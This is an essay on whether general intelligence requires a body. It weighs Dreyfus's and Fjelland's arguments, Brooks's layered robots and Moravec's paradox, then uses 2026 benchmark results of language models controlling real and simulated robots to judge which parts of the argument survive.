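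A chess program never has to work out which facts are relevant, because the position, the rules and a short record of earlier moves contain everything that bears on the result. Ordinary life has no such fixed set of relevant facts. Suppose a host asks a guest to clear the table after dinner. One glass is half full because its owner has gone outside to take a phone call, and a child has drawn on a paper napkin. A sensible guest leaves the glass and saves the drawing, though the host mentioned neither. The guest also ignores countless other facts, such as the colour of the curtains, without considering them one by one.

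The argument that a machine could not do this has four steps:

1. Acting sensibly in everyday life means picking out the few facts that matter from an unlimited number that do not.
2. No set of rules can pick them out, because every rule has exceptions, and it takes a sense of what matters to spot an exception.
3. People manage it because they have bodies and needs and grew up in a world they share with others, so some things matter to them from the start.
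4. Nothing else could do the job.

If all four are true, a machine without a body, needs and a shared world cannot be generally intelligent.

The difficulty with rules is real. Programmers of symbolic systems met one version of it as the frame problem: a program that reasons only from explicit statements cannot assume anything unstated, such as that moving a glass leaves the curtains where they were. But a neural network does not work from stated rules, so the difficulty doesn't apply to it directly. The account of how people manage is plausible. The last step is much harder to defend, because it rules out every other way of acquiring a sense of relevance, including learning it from records left by people who have one.

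### Fjelland's revival of Dreyfus

Fjelland (2020), in *Why general artificial intelligence will not be realized*, defended Dreyfus's conclusion after deep learning seemed to have answered him. Dreyfus had relied partly on the claim that programmers cannot write down tacit knowledge. Expert Go players can often say only that a position has "good shape", yet AlphaGo learned to judge positions without anyone defining good shape for it. Fjelland grants that computers can handle tacit knowledge of this kind, but replies that it belongs to an idealised world in which people have already selected the data and turned them into numbers. He argues that understanding other people requires living among them.

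He illustrates this with a thought experiment by the writer Theodore Roszak. A skilled psychiatrist in the Buchenwald concentration camp listens carefully to one desperate prisoner after another, but all of them get worse. An observer who studied only the patients' brain chemistry would miss that the camp explains their condition.

The example shows clearly that the decisive fact may lie outside the situation as described, but it is weaker as an argument that intelligence needs a body. Few readers have been in a concentration camp, and most know what the name Buchenwald means from reading or hearing about it. Fjelland answers that readers can partly understand the prisoners because they too are in the world. That may be so, but in this example a single sentence of text supplied what was missing.

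Fjelland's other argument is that computers cannot answer causal questions because they cannot intervene in the world. Correlations look the same in both directions, so to find out whether one thing causes another, someone has to change the first and see what happens to the second. During a cholera epidemic in London around 1850, the physician John Snow found that households supplied by one water company had more than eight times as many deaths as those supplied by another. He suspected the water and sealed a pump, and the epidemic ended.

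Intervening requires a way to act and observe the result, but not a human body. A program that edits a line of code and runs the tests again is intervening in Fjelland's sense. People also learn most of what they know about causes from others. They can learn that dirty water spreads cholera without closing a water pump to test it. Fjelland cited his conversations with the chatbot Mitsuku as evidence that machines lacked understanding. Mitsuku called a question about shaking hands dumb but could not say why. Language models now answer such questions easily, so those conversations no longer support his claim.

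### Brooks's robots

The roboticist Rodney Brooks made an engineer's version of the argument in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), where he criticised the assumption that a perception system could hand a reasoning program a finished description of the world. In a classic puzzle, a monkey has to reach some bananas by climbing on a box, and the program receives a description in terms of boxes, bananas and what is above what. That description would be useless for deciding whether the bananas were rotten, so whoever writes it has already decided what matters. Chess programmers make the same decision when they choose how to represent the board, but they need to make it only once.

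Brooks proposed that an intelligent system should get all its knowledge from physical sensors and express all its goals as physical action. He thought such a system would hardly need stored descriptions of the world, because "the world is its own best model" and is always up to date. For example, a robot can find out where a chair is by looking again.

Rodney Brooks built his robots in layers, each of which connected sensing to action on its own. In the lowest layer of a robot called Allen, each sonar echo acted as a repulsive force that weakened with the square of the distance. Allen added up these forces and moved in the resulting direction, so it stayed in the middle of a room until someone approached, when it moved away. A second layer made it wander in random directions, and a third made it head for distant places. Another program could follow moving objects, such as a black bin on a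 string and a pink plastic flamingo, without any internal representation of an object.

"Elephants Don't Play Chess" is right that researchers had neglected the kind of intelligence an elephant has, which is worth studying even though an elephant cannot play chess. But Brooks hoped that his approach would extend from avoiding walls to everything people do, and he admitted that this was only a hope. Many human activities, such as planning a holiday or replying to an unexpected question, depend on things that no sensor is detecting at the time.

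The machines that went furthest toward general intelligence came from an approach Brooks had dismissed. In 1990 he wrote that typed input and output were "no longer of interest" because they were not physically grounded. In September 2025 he acknowledged in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that language models had become fluent and could answer general questions with no direct experience of anything but language. He wrote that everyone had expected them to need grounding in the real world, and that their success had astonished most researchers, including him.

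### Moravec's paradox

Brooks was one of several researchers in the 1980s who noticed that skills people find easy were often hard to program into computers. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that it was comparatively easy to make a computer perform like an adult on intelligence tests or at draughts, but difficult or impossible to give it a one-year-old's perception and mobility. This is now known as Moravec's paradox.

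The usual explanation is evolutionary. By Brooks' timetable, single-celled life appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, fish about 550 million years ago and people in roughly their present form 2.5 million years ago. Writing is less than 5,000 years old. Natural selection has had so long to refine seeing and moving that people now do both without conscious effort and underestimate how hard they are. Abstract reasoning is recent, and people notice how hard it is because they are not very good at it. Brooks concluded that language and reason must be "all rather simple once the essence of being and reacting are available".

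How long a skill took to evolve may not show how hard it is to engineer. Sight is hundreds of millions of years older than writing, yet neural networks became good at labelling photographs in about 2012, several years before any could write a coherent essay. For a machine that learns from examples, the supply of examples may matter more than the skill's age. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan also doubts that Moravec's paradox predicts which problems will be hard for AI, and thinks it reflects which problems researchers find worth working on.

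Moravec's paradox gives little support to the view that intelligence needs a body, even if Moravec was right about which skills are harder. It implies that bodily skills are hard to build. Human reasoning may well depend on these skills, since evolution could only add to animals that already moved and perceived, but an engineer can start with reasoning.

### Learning from other people's bodies

A machine might learn what matters second-hand. People with bodies have written a great deal about what hurts, what spills and what makes children cry, and a model that has learned from enough of this writing may predict that the guest should save the drawing. It could also work out that a half-full glass may still belong to someone, without ever having been thirsty. People learn this way too. Someone blind from birth can learn from conversation that ripe tomatoes are red and that orange is closer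 to red than to blue. Photographs and video add things that people seldom write down, such as how far someone leans when carrying a full bucket.

Experiments suggest that text carries some kinds of knowledge much better than others. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts*, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared language models' ratings of about 4,400 words with people's ratings. Some ratings covered qualities such as how pleasant or exciting a thing is. Others covered how much people experience it through touch, smell or another sense, and how much it involves the hands, feet or other parts of the body. The models agreed with people best on features unrelated to sensing or movement, less well on sensory features and least on movement features. Models also trained on images came closer to people on the visual features.

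This fits the view that bodily experience gives human concepts something that text only partly conveys. But the result for images suggests that a new kind of data can fill some of the gap without giving the model a body. The models were from an earlier generation. A rating is also only a verbal judgement, so a model could misjudge how much the word "ladder" involves the feet and still give sound advice about climbing one.

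A body could also be useful without being necessary. A child learns what happens to dropped cups after dropping a few, whereas a model may need thousands of descriptions to learn the same thing. A body would then be an efficient source of experience, but this is a much weaker conclusion than that of the argument from relevance.

Simulation is another substitute for a physical body. A computer can calculate how a robot and its surroundings would move, so a program can practise quickly without breaking anything, and the computer can score every attempt. These are some of the advantages AlphaZero had in chess. The simulation has to be accurate in the respects that matter, which is easier for walking across a floor than for stuffing a towel into a washing machine. Whether a simulated body counts as a body is partly a matter of definition. Dreyfus was willing to call even play on an imagined chessboard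 a weak form of embodiment. By that standard, the argument that intelligence needs a body excludes hardly any machine that acts on something and receives the result.

### What fingertips do

The case for the body is much stronger when the task is to pick something up. Brooks's 2025 essay describes two videos from the laboratory of Roland Johansson, who studies touch at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips, but she can still see the match, feel with the rest of her hand and sense the forces in her muscles. She fails several times to pick a match out of the box, cannot pick up one that has fallen on the table, and then fumbles to turn a match the right way round. She eventually lights it, but takes about four times as long.

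This is only one person, but the difference is large and the reason is fairly clear. A camera can show where the fingers are, but it can't directly measure how hard they press, and the fingers often hide where they touch the object. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, around 1,000 of them at the tip of each finger. Some respond to gentle indentation and help us feel shape and texture. Others detect the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip, so we can tighten our grip before dropping it.

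Brooks argues that humanoid robots will not become dexterous by watching videos of people. Networks that recognise speech, label pictures and write text all learned from signals that people had already found ways to record for one another. Telephone engineers, for example, worked out which parts of a voice a distant listener needs to understand it, and speech recognition still uses some of their methods. No comparable technology exists for recording, storing and replaying touch. Figure and Tesla had announced plans to train humanoid robots on video of people doing everyday tasks. In Brooks's view, these recordings leave out much of the information needed to control a hand.

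Brooks is probably right that video alone is not enough to teach robots many tasks. Video could still be useful, because a robot could learn the outline of a movement by watching and then learn the right force by practising with its own sensors. His argument also depends on the present lack of touch data, so a good touch recorder would weaken it considerably. Brooks has a commercial stake in the question, since his company sells warehouse robots on wheels and he complains of investors who expect two-legged robots to replace them.

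Researchers are already trying to record touch. A group led by Pulkit Agrawal at MIT has built a glove with a robot hand fixed about ten centimetres from the wearer's own. The robot hand copies the wearer's finger movements while sensors in its fingers and palm record what it touches. The wearer feels resistance at the joints but no contact on the skin. The device records movement and touch together but misses much of what a bare hand would feel.

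Brooks also doubts that robots are learning the right kind of skill. Researchers usually train a policy, which maps the current sensor readings directly to the next action, like a chess program's policy network. He suspects that people working with their hands often follow a plan and adjust it by touch. If so, manual skill, like chess skill, combines immediate response with planning.

### Robots in late 2026

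In November 2026 Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5, a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) describes a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. A humanoid robot with five-fingered hands picked loose metal brackets out of bins and placed them in the right containers, succeeding 96 percent of the time. A second model tracked the work while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands.

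This is good evidence that a robot can handle parts in a real factory, but the task was narrow and the trial was a proof of concept. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), from a Chinese news site, reports that Google did not disclose the number of attempts, how long they took or the speed of the line. If the 96 percent applies to each bracket separately, the robot would place ten in a row correctly about two times in three (0.96^10). Brooks predicted in 2025 that the first profitable use of humanoid robots with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. The trial does not refute his prediction, because nobody has shown that it was profitable.

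The progress of general language models is more surprising. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports a test in which such models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The ten tasks included playing a tune on a toy piano, watering plants and moving a chess piece to give checkmate. Each model practised each task five times and then attempted it in ten new scenes. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 attempts, while Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 43.

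Astra succeeded in every attempt at the toy piano, the abacus and fitting a part onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation attempt. These four tasks account for 40 of Astra's 61 successes, so it succeeded in only about a third of its attempts at the other six. No model got any laundry into the washing machine and left it there.

A model could keep only its written notes and code between practice and test, so it had to put whatever it learned into words or code. Polanyi, by contrast, described skilled performers as knowing more than they can tell. Notes may be enough for finding the keys of a piano, but they are probably a poor way to remember how hard to grip a wet plate. The test does not show that this is why the models failed.

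Tests on real robots show similar contrasts. The table's figures for a real arm come from 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), and those for Gemini come from 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026).

| Model and robot | Better result | Worse result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, real arm | Block into a bowl, 19 of 20 | Round puzzle piece into its slot, 2 of 20 |
| Gemini Robotics 2.5, real robot | Closing a toolbox lid, 93% | Sweeping rubbish into a dustpan, 52% |
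| All language models tested, simulated humanoid | Walking to a goal, every attempt | Dish into a dishwasher rack, 5 of 90 |

A block can land anywhere in a bowl, but a puzzle piece has to meet its slot at the right place and angle, and a person would feel for the edge to line it up. The previous model scored zero on both tasks in the table, so Gemini's results are a reason not to treat any such failure as permanent.

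The language models are improving quickly too. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports tests by the robotics company XDOF, which gives each model 30 attempts at each of 16 tasks on real two-armed robots. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 19.6 percent of attempts, and two months later GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2 percent. The newer model tied a knot in a rope and unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), from a company that evaluates robots, ranks general language models first and second on its index of robot control, ahead of every system designed for robots. It also reports that robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

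When a language model controls a robot, other software usually handles the fastest part of the work. GPT-6 Astra decided where the gripper should go, and a conventional program calculated the angle of each joint. When Astra had to control a four-legged robot's walking directly, which required 50 commands a second, it was too slow, and the robot ran for only five seconds. People also seem to rely on faster, less conscious processes for balance.

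### Which parts of the argument survive

It now seems that a machine can think well about the world without first having a body of its own. Language models give useful answers about cooking, illness and family quarrels without having experienced any of them. Machines can also be built in a different order from Brooks's, which put sensing and acting first and reasoning last. GPT-6 Astra acquired general knowledge first and could use much of it to act when people connected it to a robot arm. According to 机器之心, it had no special training for robots.

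The famous proofs that AI models have found are weaker evidence against Dreyfus and Fjelland than they may seem, because in mathematics, as in chess, the formal statement of a problem settles what counts as a solution. Open-ended work is a better test, and the strongest models still often fall short at it. The lack of a body might be part of the reason, but so might the shortage of feedback on such work, which would also explain why the models do so much better at programming. To separate the two explanations, researchers could take two identical models, give one of them long experience of controlling a robot, and then compare their judgement on work unrelated to robots.

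A weaker form of the claim about a shared world still stands. General intelligence may depend on bodies at some point in its history, even if the machine itself has none. Language models learned what matters to people from text and pictures made by people with bodies. AlphaZero learned chess without any human games, but no machine has learned, without human records, why a guest should save a child's drawing.

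The results also leave the argument about touch largely intact, but as an argument about particular tasks rather than intelligence as a whole. A robot that can't feel an object slipping has to watch for the slip, and with a wet plate it may see it too late. This is a serious limitation in a kitchen or an operating theatre, but it hardly matters for choosing a chess move or checking a contract.

Needs are the hardest part to test. A model may predict that the child will be upset without caring about the child. Dreyfus and Fjelland would call that difference decisive, but it can affect what the machine does only where prediction and concern lead to different actions. This is most likely to happen in a situation so unfamiliar that nothing people have written offers guidance. A person could still ask what they would want in that situation, while a model would have to extend what it had learned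 from other cases.
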